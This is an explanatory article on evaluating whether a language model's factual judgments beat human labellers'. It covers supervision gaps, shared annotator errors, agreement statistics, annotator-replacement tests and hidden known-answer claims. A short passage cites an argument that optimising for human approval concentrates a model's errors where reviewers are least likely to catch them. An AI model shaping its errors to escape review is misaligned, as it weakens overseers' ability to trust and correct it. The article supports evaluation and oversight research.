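# Using a model's answers as ground truth on checkable facts: how to tell that it is more accurate than human judges

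## Why a more accurate model is hard to recognise

People who build and test language models usually measure a model's factual accuracy by having human judges mark a set of statements true or false, then counting how often the model's answers match. This works while the judges are more accurate than the model. Once the model is more accurate than the judges, the same procedure counts some of its correct answers as errors, so anyone who wants to rely on the model needs other evidence that it is the better judge.

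Suppose three people mark as true the statement that the Pelješac peninsula in Croatia had no roads until 1946, and a model marks it false. Nobody can tell from these four answers alone who is right, because the three people may all have read the same encyclopedia article and the model may have made up a road.

The three judges are invented, but the sentence about Pelješac comes from one of Wikipedia's "featured articles", the 0.1% that have passed a review for accuracy and hold the site's highest quality rating. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025), a Wikipedia editor since 2003, describes asking ChatGPT 5 every day for a month to find an error in that day's featured article. ChatGPT called the sentence false and cited a road from the Napoleonic period. Bayer checked the article's source, according to which the peninsula had no roads *for vehicles* until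 1946, but the French had built some primitive ones, fit only for pack animals, early in the nineteenth century. So the model was right about the sentence as written.

Two days earlier ChatGPT had objected, citing coordinates, to the statement that Tell es-Sakan, an archaeological site in Gaza, lies less than a mile inland. The article was correct, and ChatGPT had measured the distance to the wrong point on the coast. Before Bayer checked them, the two objections looked much the same, because each was a confident correction, with references, of a sentence that human reviewers had let through. Over the month Bayer confirmed 38 of the 56 errors that ChatGPT reported. That is a respectable share for such carefully reviewed articles, though the prompt required at least one error per article, which encourages strained objections, and Bayer alone decided which objections were correct.

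### Human labels as ground truth

A *claim* is a single factual statement, true or false, that a person could check with enough time and sources. *Ground truth* means the answers that a tester treats as correct when scoring other answers. Despite the name, these answers may contain errors.

The term "ground truth" comes from remote sensing. By 1972 NASA was using it for data collected on site about materials on the earth's surface, which helped calibrate measurements made from a distance. Machine learning took over the term, but most of its tasks had no site to inspect, so developers asked people instead. In supervised learning, they adjust a model until its outputs match human labels on many examples, then test it on labelled examples they held back. As long as people could recognise a cat or a false sentence far more reliably than any program, their answers were the best standard available.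 Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgement now enters at every stage: people select training data, express the preferences from which models learn, audit the finished systems and oversee them at work.

Labels used as ground truth can be unreliable, even when experts provide them. *Who Said What* (2017), a paper on training neural networks with the opinions of several medical experts, reports that two experts looking at the same image agreed only 55.4% of the time. An expert who saw the same image again later gave the same opinion 70.7% of the time. The paper also states the natural worry that the quality of the labels should limit the quality of the network. If it did, a model could never judge more accurately than its labellers, and there would be no more accurate model to recognise.

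Human judges are sometimes less accurate than the model they are meant to correct. Their shortfall in accuracy on a stated set of claims is called the *supervision gap*. If the model is right on 90% of the claims and the judges on 80%, the gap is ten percentage points. The same judges may be well ahead of the same model on another subject. Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind, in the talk *Scalable Oversight*, describes the worrying point as the one where human supervision can no longer cope with what the model produces. A tester can pass that point without noticing, because a flawless model would score only 80% when graded against the answers of judges who are right 80% of the time, and a worse model can even score higher than a better one.

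### Why checkable facts are the test case

On many tasks, "more accurate than humans" has no clear meaning. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives the example of text comprehension, where a sentence means roughly what the average reader takes it to mean, so a model cannot be more accurate than readers in general. Content moderation is similar wherever a platform defines the right decision as the majority vote of its raters. But whether Pelješac had a road in 1900 does not depend on what people believe, so even a unanimous panel could be wrong about it.

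Bridgers chose factuality as a case study partly because its ground truth is arguably more objective than a judgement of preference or quality. People still find the work hard, which leaves room for a model to do better. It is hard more because it takes time and skill than because the facts are obscure. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind rating study, paid online raters rated about 25 sentences an hour, spending less than two and a half minutes on each. Bayer often needed considerable time just to learn enough about a topic to check one objection.

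People who could find an answer often don't look. For five years, the Wikipedia article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, gave the building 67 stories in its opening and 70 in its information box. The figure of 70 apparently came from vandalism in 2020. Readers needed no expertise to spot the contradiction, yet it remained even on the day the article appeared on Wikipedia's main page. An error in the dates of an American politician's term lasted almost thirteen years.

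Other claims are hard to settle even with careful checking. The article on the red-billed quelea, an African bird, gave 2000 as the year the species arrived on the island of Réunion, while ChatGPT dated the first observations to 2002. Bayer concluded from French-language sources, which mentioned a colony in 2001, that ChatGPT's date was wrong, but could not establish whether the article's date was right. Another dispute was about a definition. The article on Nizaa, a language of the Bantoid group, called it the only Bantoid language that allows several suffixes on one verb. According to ChatGPT, this was wrong because the Bantu languages, which are also Bantoid, routinely allow it. The article's source had used a different definition of "Bantoid" from Wikipedia's. Two competent judges can disagree about such a claim without either making a factual mistake, so its terms must be defined before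 it can be checked.

A researcher who is willing to do the checking can still usually find out afterwards who was right about a fact. Checkable claims are therefore good for testing methods of comparison before anyone needs them for questions that no human can check.

### How a model can surpass its labellers

A model can be more accurate than the individual judges who labelled its training data, because combining their judgments can remove many of their errors. Suppose five judges are each right on 80% of claims and err independently, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. Their majority is right whenever at least three of them are. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.48% (there are ten ways to pick the three), exactly four with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 40.96%, and all five with probability 0.8⁵ = 32.77%. The majority is therefore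 right on 94.2% of claims, compared with 80% for each judge.

A model can end up giving the same answers as this majority. Training pushes it to reproduce the distribution of answers in its data, so if 80% of labellers would call a claim false, the model learns to give "false" a probability of about 80%. If it always gives its most probable answer, it gives the majority's answer and can therefore outperform the best of the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a model cannot do this if it draws its answers at random from the learned probabilities, at least in their idealised setting where everyone contributes equally. A model that always gives its most probable answer can also outperform a single labeller who makes random mistakes, because it gives the answer that labeller would usually give.

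Zhang and colleagues tested this by training chess models on the games of players below a fixed rating, without giving the models the players' ratings. The models trained on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500 when they nearly always chose their most probable move. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues connect to a lack of diversity in the data.

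*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model trained on text about fictional people and places from 100 simulated sources. Each source had only 20% of the facts right, but the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly. This was possible because a source that was wrong about someone's birthplace, for example, named a random other place, so the true one, at 20%, was still the most common answer. Errors can't scatter like this on a true-or-false question, which has only one wrong answer. If 100 independent judges were each right on only 20% of true-or-false claims, their majority would almost always be wrong. The simulation is therefore encouraging for open questions but a poor guide to labelling claims as true or false.

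All of this depends on errors that differ from judge to judge. *Shared errors* are mistakes that two judges make on the same claims more often than chance would produce. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, supply a way to see why they are so stubborn. They treat a label as a measurement and write the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as

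Y(i,j,t) = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i,j,t)

Here μ(j) is the true answer. β(j) is error caused by the item, such as the ambiguity of a claim about a study "proving" that coffee cures depression. ρ(i) is error caused by the annotator. For example, someone without medical knowledge may consistently reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. The last term is momentary error, as when a tired annotator gets an easy claim about Venus wrong the second time they see it. Averaging the labels of many annotators shrinks momentary errors towards zero, and personal errors too if they point in different directions. β(j) remains at full size because every annotator's label contains it. If all the annotators lack the same medical training, their personal errors point in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove those either.

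Voting can help much less when judges tend to get the same claims wrong. If the five judges still average 80%, but each is right 95% of the time on seven claims out of ten and 45% of the time on the other three, their majority is right on 99.9% of the easy claims and 40.7% of the hard ones, or 82.1% overall. Voting then loses nearly all its benefit, and on the hard claims it does slightly worse than one judge alone. Real raters seem to be closer to this case than to independence. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the majority of about five raters reached 80.6%, up from 75.1% for single raters, while independent errors would have given roughly 90%.

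A model trained on human labels may learn the errors that most labellers share, because nothing in the labels distinguishes a common mistake from a commonly known fact. Training for human approval can add to the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that when AI agents do research, optimising for approval leaves errors concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If the same is true of factual answers, and there is no obvious reason why it should not be, then agreement between a model and its judges is weakest as evidence on the claims where the judges are least reliable.

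A model can avoid shared errors in some cases. People tend to write about what they know, so a model trained on their writing can learn hydrology mostly from hydrologists. Abreu and colleagues show that this works when the source that is more accurate on a subject also writes about it more. With enough such specialists, their model came close to perfect accuracy, although each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. It works badly when the people who write most about a subject are the least accurate. Cunningham notes that a model will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. A model with a search tool can also look facts up. ChatGPT supported its objection about Pelješac with a local tourist board's account of the old road, which didn't depend on anybody's labels.

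Researchers study the effect directly by training a strong model on labels from a weaker model, which stands in for the human labeller. They report the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a method tuned by humans recovered 0.23 of the gap on a set of chat data, and a team of AI agents raised this to 0.97 in five more days. So a student can be much more accurate than its teacher. But calculating the gap recovered requires correct labels, which a tester whose only labels come from the weaker judge does not have.

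### Three questions that are easy to confuse

There are three separate questions: whether a model is accurate, whether it is more accurate than particular people, and whether its answers should replace theirs. People often present evidence on one as evidence on another.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims then circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about it. This is good evidence that models still get facts wrong, but it doesn't show whether they do so more often than people, because nobody put the same questions to a human panel under the same conditions.

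Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, is far more enthusiastic about how AI compares with people. Caulfield left an AI agent to check 82 photographs from social media overnight and judged the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". In one case, the agent exposed a supposed 2004 snapshot partly by noticing Xbox copies of a game that did not reach shops in that format until 2005. The examples are impressive, but Caulfield built the agent and gives no count of its errors and no human results on the same photographs. McVerry (2026), in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, reports a Penn State experiment with 291 participants, but it measured whom people believe, not who is right.

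Anyone claiming that a model is "more accurate than people" also has to specify which people. Cunningham distinguishes beating the average person, beating the average of everyone's answers, beating the best person, and beating whichever person is best on each question. For example, a model that is right 85% of the time is more accurate than each of the five independent judges above but clearly less accurate than their majority vote. Cunningham adds that many benchmarks use human labels as ground truth, "meaning we wouldn't know when computers do pass us by".

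Even if a model wins a fair comparison, with 95% of claims right against the judges' 90%, replacing the judges may be a mistake. If nearly all the model's errors concern drug doses and the judges' errors concern film releases, a hospital should keep its judges. Caulfield, though enthusiastic, still says that the agent's work requires human validation. The decision depends on how much harm the errors would do and whether anyone would catch them, which a single accuracy figure doesn't measure.

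Testers can compare the accuracy of the model and the human judges in several ways. They can test both on claims whose truth they already know from an independent source. They can also have someone who favours neither side settle the claims on which the model and the judges disagree. Statisticians can estimate accuracy without knowing any true answers, using the pattern of who agrees with whom, provided their assumptions about shared errors hold. The model's consistency, explanations and past record are weaker, indirect evidence.

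## What comparison with human labels can and cannot show

Suppose human judges are right on 80% of a set of true-or-false claims. A model is right on all of those and on half of the rest, so its true accuracy is 90%. Scored against the human labels, the model gets credit for the 80% of claims that both get right. It also gets credit for the 10% that both get wrong, because a true-or-false claim has only one wrong answer, so their answers match. The last 10%, where the model is right and the humans are wrong, count as model errors. The model's score is therefore 90%, which happens to match its true accuracy.

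If the model improves until it is right on 95% of the claims, its score falls to 85%, because each newly corrected answer counts as an error against the human labels. A flawless model would score 80%. As long as the model is right wherever the humans are, each additional point of supervision gap lowers its score by a point. A model with an accuracy of only 70% would also score 90% if it repeated every human mistake and made half as many again of its own. A tester who sees only a score of 90% therefore cannot tell whether the model is ten points more accurate than the judges or ten points less.

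Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove the general result. If a judge answers true-or-false questions and every model in a set is right whenever the judge is, then scoring the models against the judge's answers ranks them in the reverse of their true order. Every model agrees with the judge on the questions the judge gets right, and on the rest a model agrees exactly when it is wrong too. A model's score is therefore the judge's accuracy plus the model's own error rate, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

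The result depends on the condition that the models are right wherever the judge is. If the model's errors are instead independent of the humans' errors, its expected score is *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *h*), where *a* is the model's accuracy and *h* the humans'. With humans who are right 80% of the time, the two cases look like this:

| True accuracy of the model | Score if the model is right wherever the humans are | Score if errors are independent |
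|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 85% | 77% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

When errors are independent, the scores are far too low but in the right order. Someone who knew the errors were independent could therefore rank models correctly even with poor labels, given enough claims. The order reverses in the middle column because the models there differ from one another only on claims that the humans get wrong.

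Real comparisons fall somewhere between the two. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research in which the better of two machine classifiers was usually right wherever the worse one was. They illustrate the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They took Claude Sonnet's answers and replaced some of the wrong ones with right ones to create a series of fictitious, increasingly accurate models. When they graded this series against the answers of GPT-4, which is right on 84% of the questions, the ranking was badly distorted. When they graded ten real models against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate, the ranking was strongly scrambled, though not fully reversed.

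### High agreement leaves room for large errors

Researchers often justify imperfect labels by reporting how often they match better ones. Dorner and colleagues show that this rate guarantees little about the accuracy of a model's score. If the labels grade a model's answers correctly a share *r* of the time, the score can still be off by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction, since the grading mistakes may all be right answers marked wrong or all wrong answers marked right. For true-or-false claims, *r* is the accuracy of the labels.

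Suppose human judges label 100 claims and get 90 right. Model A is right on all ten claims that the humans get wrong and on 75 of the other 90, so its accuracy is 85%, but it agrees with only 75% of the human labels. Model B is wrong on all ten and right on 70 of the others, so its accuracy is 70%, but it agrees with 80% of the labels. Scoring the models against the human labels therefore ranks B above A, although A is 15 points more accurate. Such a reversal is possible whenever the true accuracies of two models differ by less than 2(1 − *r*), where *r* is the accuracy of the labels. This threshold is 20 points here and 40 points if the humans are right 80% of the time. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so ruling out a reversal between them without further assumptions would require labels that are more than 99% accurate.

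This is a worst case, and human errors will rarely be distributed this badly, but the agreement rate doesn't show how they are distributed. Dorner and colleagues write mainly about models that grade other models, but they point out that their results hold for any biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowd workers. The remedy is to check whether some of the claims are actually true, though they also derive a limit on how much of that checking can be replaced by labels from such evaluators.

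### What agreement among people is evidence of

When nobody has the correct answers, researchers usually judge labels by how well the people who produced them agree. They call these people annotators and the measure *inter-annotator agreement*. A common version, Krippendorff's alpha, is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If half of all labels are "true" and half "false", two random labels disagree half the time, so annotators who disagree on 10% of claims have an alpha of 1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

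*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes the usual reasoning that annotators who agree consistently probably understand the guidelines in the same way and can be expected to apply them consistently. Such agreement is a good reason to trust the instructions but a weaker reason to trust the answers, because people can apply the same guidelines consistently and still share a false belief.

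Agreement between annotators raises the chance that a label is right. For *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a study of scientific papers that misrepresent the work they cite, an expert reviewed labels on which two annotators had agreed. The expert confirmed all of them in one part of the data and 83.3% in the other, where both annotators had labelled only 15 of the same citations. The study concludes that labels with agreement are "almost always correct", which overstates the result for the second part.

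Models can agree on a mistake too. In *NepPlural* (2026), a dataset of Nepali comments about migration, several language models had to say which persona, if any, each comment expressed. The models agreed with one another more than native speakers did, but they scored only 0.47 to 0.50 out of 1 against the human reference labels because they confidently assigned personas to 116 comments in which people saw none. A researcher who had checked only whether the models agreed would have accepted their labels. Unanimous human judges can also be wrong when a model disagrees with them, but researchers normally side with the humans without looking further.

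### The Alternative Annotator Test

Simply scoring a model against a majority vote also leaves it unclear what score the model needs, because individual people don't match the majority perfectly either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) addresses this by comparing the model with each annotator under the same conditions. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that all of them have labelled.

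The tester holds out one annotator and uses the others as the reference. For each item, the tester calculates what share of the remaining annotators agree with the model's label and what share agree with the held-out annotator's. Whichever label has the higher share earns a point for the model or the annotator who gave it, and both get a point in a tie. The model's "advantage probability" is its average number of points per item, and the held-out annotator's is calculated the same way.

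Calderon and colleagues allow the model to do worse than a person by up to a margin, ε, because it is cheaper. They recommend a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model wins a comparison if a t-test shows that the person's lead is significantly smaller than the margin. The tester repeats the procedure with each annotator held out in turn, corrects for the number of comparisons, and accepts the model as a replacement if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

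Suppose that on 100 claims the model and the held-out person tie on 80, the model alone is closer to the other annotators on 8, and the person alone is closer on 12. The advantage probabilities are 0.88 for the model and 0.92 for the person. The person's lead of 0.04 is clearly within the expert margin of 0.2, so the model wins. With the crowd-worker margin of 0.1, the model loses, because 100 claims are too few to exclude a true lead of 0.1 (the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.09). So a model can pass the test while being further from the other annotators than the person it would replace. That standard is reasonable for someone deciding how to spend an annotation budget, but passing it is not evidence that the model is the better judge.

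Even when a model wins with no margin, the result shows only that its labels are closer to the other people's. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the labels are categories, the model that would do best on their test is one that always predicts the annotators' majority vote. It reaches the highest possible advantage probability, 1, by copying the majority, including all its mistakes. A model that always gave the correct answer would do worse wherever the majority was wrong.

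Papers sometimes blur this difference. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), a study of how models handle questions with false assumptions, used the test to check a model that scored answers. Three graduate students scored the same answers, and the study reports that the model was "able to outperform humans" in all cases. The test measured whether the model's score was closer to the average of two students' scores than the third student's score was.

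### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label every item. This is often impractical for fact-checking, where one person may manage only a few long documents. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement by comparing panels of labels instead of individual people. A panel is a set of labels for the same item, usually three, regardless of who gave them.

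The procedure relies on resampling, which shows how much a result would vary if the researchers had happened to collect slightly different data. In each round, the tester

1. draws as many items as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all;
2. draws three human labels for each of these items, which form the all-human panel;
3. replaces one of the three, chosen at random, with the model's label, which gives the mixed panel;
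4. calculates Krippendorff's alpha over all the items, once for the human panels (*R*ₕ) and once for the mixed panels (*R*ₘ).

The difference *R*ₘ − *R*ₕ is the change in agreement caused by the model. If it is positive, the model fits in with two humans better than a third human does. As in the older test, a small loss is acceptable, but here the margin adapts to the data. For panels of three it is

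ε = 0.1 × (1 − *R*ₕ)

so the model may increase the humans' disagreement by at most a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.04. If it is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01. For larger panels the margin shrinks in proportion, since one label among ten changes agreement less than one among three.

After several hundred rounds, the tester adds the margin to each round's change in agreement and takes the fifth percentile of the results. The model passes if this number is above zero, which means that its loss of agreement stayed within the margin in about 95% of the rounds.

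Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can process every kind of data, so there were 201 model-dataset pairs. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 pairs (35.3%). With each model's best prompting method, they passed in 95 (47.3%). Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set about persuasion or one about loneliness. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompting method.

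In 49 of the 71 passes, the mixed panel agreed more than the human panel. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is a better choice than another annotator from the same pool. Whether higher agreement also indicates higher accuracy depends on how people make mistakes.

### When human errors are independent

Omar and colleagues checked whether their test picks out accurate models by simulating data in which they knew the true label of every item. Each simulated human gave the true label with probability 1 − η, and otherwise gave a label drawn at random from the overall distribution of labels, which could also be the true one by chance. The simulated model did the same with its own value of η. In the basic version, with four possible labels and 200 items, models that were less noisy than the humans passed 98% of the time, and noisier ones about 1% of the time. With only two possible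 labels, as for true-or-false claims, the less noisy models passed 82% of the time.

These results are good, but they come from simulated humans who err independently of each other. When errors are independent, judges agree more often on correct answers than on wrong ones, so whoever agrees most with the group is usually also right most often. Under this assumption, a pass is evidence about accuracy, and statisticians can even estimate accuracy from agreement alone.

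Omar and colleagues also tested the effect of a shared bias. For each item they picked one wrong label, and annotators who made an error chose that label half the time. When only the humans had this bias, better models passed 91% of the time and worse ones 2%. When the model had it too, the figures were 100% and 2%. The test therefore works well even when people tend to choose the same wrong answer.

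But this is a mild form of shared error. In the simulation, people share only the choice of wrong label; one person's error on an item doesn't make another person's error on it more likely. Even at the highest noise level, 0.5, the true label remains the most likely answer to every item. The simulations therefore contain no claims that most people get wrong, which is where a more accurate model would differ most from its judges.

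One of the real datasets, CIFAR-10H, consists of small photographs that many people have sorted into ten categories, and its original labels serve as reference answers. On the 300 photographs in the experiment, the average person was right 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues compared 45 combinations of model and prompting method. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the other 36 did. This strongly supports the test on a task that people do well, but checking facts under time pressure is harder, and the raters in the Google DeepMind study seem to have made many of the same errors as one another.

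### How a correct model can fail

In a hypothetical large set of true-or-false claims, one fifth concern common misconceptions. Each human gives the popular answer to each claim with probability 95%, independently of the other humans. The popular answer is wrong on the misconceptions and right on the rest. Humans and models each label half of the claims "true", so the disagreement expected by chance is 0.5.

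Two humans disagree when exactly one of them gives the popular answer, which happens on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of claims. Human agreement is then 1 − 0.095 ÷ 0.5 = 0.81, which most researchers would consider very good. The margin is 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019, so a model passes only if mixed-panel agreement is above about 0.79.

A perfect model disagrees with a given human on 5% of the ordinary claims and 95% of the misconceptions, or 23% overall. A mixed panel of three labels contains one human-human pair and two human-model pairs. Its average disagreement is (9.5% + 2 × 23%) ÷ 3 = 18.5%, so its agreement is 1 − 0.185 ÷ 0.5 = 0.63. The perfect model fails by a wide margin, and labelling more claims would only make the failure more certain. A second model, which always gives the popular answer, disagrees with each human on 5% of claims. It raises the panel's agreement to 0.87 and passes, although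 it is wrong about every misconception.

The Alternative Annotator Test gives the same verdicts if the humans are crowd workers. The held-out human beats the perfect model by about 0.135, which is more than the permitted 0.1. The model that repeats popular answers beats the human by about 0.045.

The humans in this example are nearly unanimous in their errors, but the comparison can also mislead when judges share errors less strongly. In the earlier voting example, 70% of the claims are easy and the judges are right on them 95% of the time, while on the hard claims they are right 45% of the time. With the same assumption about chance, their agreement is 0.57. A perfect model raises it to 0.59, so it passes if there are enough claims. But a model that is right on all the easy claims and wrong on all the hard ones raises agreement to 0.63. It passes and ranks above the perfect model, even though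 it is only 70% accurate, which is worse than the average judge.

A simple rule explains these results. Suppose that, on a given claim, each human errs independently with probability *e*. Two humans then disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), and a perfect model disagrees with a human with probability *e*, which is smaller as long as *e* is below one half. A perfect model therefore agrees with a human more often than another human would on claims that most people get right, and less often on claims that most people get wrong. Whether it passes the test depends on the mix of claims.

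A failure is just as ambiguous. On the loneliness dataset, human agreement was 0.90, and replacing one human label with one from Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered it to 0.57 with the standard prompt. The model most likely labelled badly, since people who agree that closely on a well-explained task are usually right. But a perfect model would also cause a large drop if the human judges shared misconceptions, as in the example above. Someone has to look at the items themselves to tell which explanation is correct.

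### Where these tests are the right tool

Omar and colleagues developed their test for tasks on which "human judgment defines the correct label", and do not present it as a way to find the more accurate judge of facts. They contrast these tasks with checking whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is correct. They write that the test "cannot detect errors that the LLM shares with the human annotators", and that this is true of every test that uses human labels as its reference. Calderon and colleagues likewise assume that no independently established labels are available, and approximate them with the annotators' collective answers.

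On tasks of that kind, the tests measure what researchers want to know. If the aim is to learn whether readers find a sentence ironic or a review favourable, a judgment that all readers share can hardly be wrong. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, required comparing large numbers of written descriptions. Three graduate students judged 50 pairs, and a model that beat all three under the Alternative Annotator Test could reasonably judge the rest.

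The choice of annotators matters even here. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed AltRA-Test when the panels came from the whole pool of annotators. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately within 13 groups, defined by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed in all of them. The test is also unreliable when annotators hardly agree with one another. In simulations where human agreement was below 0.05, a model that labelled at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could make a model look good by choosing weak annotators, and want researchers to report human agreement with every result.

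For checkable facts, tests against human labels are useful as a first screen. A model that does much worse than people on claims they rarely get wrong is probably not ready to replace them. About 100 labelled claims are often enough to detect this, although true-or-false labels require more claims.

Calderon and colleagues also describe two changes that bring their test closer to measuring accuracy. If one trusted expert has labelled some of the items, the tester can compare the model and the ordinary annotators with the expert instead of with one another, which makes the result as reliable as the expert. If the correct answers are available, the tester uses them instead of the expert's labels and sets the margin to zero, because the aim is now to find the better judge and not the cheaper one. The test then shows how many people the model beats, which an average can hide. For example, if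 a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

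## Testing model and humans on claims whose answers are already known

The most direct way to find out whether a model is more accurate than human judges is to test both on *known-answer claims*, which are claims whose truth or falsity has been established without relying on either. For example, a tester who takes the statement that ethanol boils at 78 °C and changes the figure to 87 °C knows that the new statement is false without asking the model or the judges. A flawless model scores 100% on such claims however often the human judges are wrong, whereas if it were scored against human labels, each wrong label would lower its score.

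In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) wanted labels for claims in "deep research reports", long reviews of the scientific literature that AI agents write after searching the web. They doubted that even specialists could label these claims reliably, so they hid claims with known answers among the ordinary ones. Specialists working without AI assistance labeled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

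### Setting up the comparison

A tester first has to choose which claims to test, and the natural choice is the kind that the model would label in practice. The tester also needs a written rule for verdicts before anyone answers. Otherwise, a dispute about the meaning of "Bantoid", for example, would count as someone's factual error. Under Huang and colleagues' rule, a sentence counts as supported only if sources cover every factual element in it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. The rule excludes sentences that express only opinions or plans.

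The human judges should be the people whose labels the model might replace, or the best people available if the claim is that the model beats experts. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each with at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in their field. They preferred students to professors because professors in a pilot study often had a weaker grasp of fine details. Each student wrote six research questions, AI agents wrote reports answering them, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The students earned about $30 an hour on average and had to pass the hidden test to receive full pay.

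The accuracy of human judges depends as much on their time as on their expertise. Outside specialists and in-house staff together spent more than 400 hours on the project's 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim over several rounds of checking. The paid raters in the Google DeepMind study spent less than a tenth as long on each sentence, so a model could be more accurate than the raters but less accurate than the specialists.

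If the model can search the web and the people can't, the model may score higher only because it searched. Giving both sides the same tools is the right way to find out who judges better. Someone choosing between two existing services will learn more by letting each side work as it normally does and recording what each costs.

A published "expert baseline" can measure something other than human performance, so it helps to check how it was obtained. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a collection of correct and flawed solutions to difficult problems, reports such baselines beside the models' scores. For the medical problems, the baseline is a human clinician's performance. For two sets of science and mathematics problems, it is how often OpenAI's o3, after seeing the solutions that the experts had labelled, agreed with the experts about where the first error was. That may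 be a sensible upper limit for the task, but it doesn't show how well an unaided person would do.

The model and the humans then judge the same claims. People may take more care over claims they recognise as a test, so it helps to mix these with ordinary ones. In the DeepFact project, test claims made up about a quarter of the items, and the specialists knew that some items were tests but not which ones. The model shouldn't get any hint about which claims are tests either. The tester should also choose the model and its prompt using a separate set of claims, because if they try twenty prompts on the test claims and report the best one, its score will be partly due to luck.

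### True statements altered to contain an error

Huang and colleagues made their false claims by altering sentences from the AI-written reports. They had already drawn up a list of error types from a pilot study of real mistakes, which covered faults in collecting, analysing and generalising from evidence. One altered sentence swaps two citations, so that a finding about antibiotic resistance in soil is credited to the wrong paper. Another changes about one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third says that persistence is the main factor behind language learners' listening scores, when the original sentence called it one of several.

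This method takes little work because the tester only has to confirm that the change introduced an error. That check still needs care, because the original sentence may itself be wrong and a careless change can make it true. Huang and colleagues checked every altered sentence by hand.

Altered claims resemble real mistakes only as far as the tester understands real mistakes. Some mistakes are hard to create by changing one sentence, such as a report's failure to mention a larger study that found the opposite. Judges may also be able to spot altered claims without checking the facts. In two of the three examples that Huang and colleagues print, the original sentence ends with a web link and the altered one does not, and they chose their true claims from sentences with explicit citations. The missing links may only reflect how the paper presents the examples. But if the judges saw the claims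 in that form, an agent could have done well by rejecting every sentence without a link.

A judge can also reject a false claim for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues therefore score models twice on most of the flawed solutions, once on whether they call the solution flawed and once on whether they find the error a human expert found. The second score is easy to add for altered claims because the tester knows what changed.

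The original statement may be in the model's training data. If a tester alters a sentence from a popular Wikipedia article, a model can detect the change because it has memorized the original wording, which is a different skill from checking a new claim. Using newly written reports reduces this problem, although the papers they cite may still be in the training data. Once someone publishes a set of test claims with its answers, later models may have trained on both.

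### Narrow statements traced to a primary record

A second method is to find a record that settles the claim, such as a land register, a table of results or a clinical trial register. One AI-written report in Huang and colleagues' collection stated that the PILLAR trial had found in 2024 that 75% of its American participants preferred injections against HIV to daily pills. According to the trial register, the study was due to finish in December 2025, and the press release the report cited didn't mention the trial. Unlike an altered sentence, this is a mistake an AI agent really made.

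The evidence behind a known answer has to match the claim closely. SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims, labels as true the statement that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind the label found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but its figures suggested a higher risk for carriers of a rare one. A judge who knows this would be marked wrong for correctly rejecting the broad statement.

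For this reason, testers prefer narrow statements with a single figure or date. Their tests therefore leave out claims that require a judge to combine several papers or decide between conflicting ones, such as the claim that one scheduling method is the most promising for construction projects. Specialists may have their largest advantage or disadvantage on these claims.

Huang and colleagues obtained their true claims by picking sentences of narrow scope with explicit citations, having a language model check whether the cited source supported each one, and then reviewing the claims themselves. The language model check is a weakness when the claims are used to compare an AI agent with humans. It removes true claims that the model fails to recognise as true, and an agent built on a similar model would probably have failed on some of the same ones. The remaining true claims are then easier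 for the agent than true claims in general.

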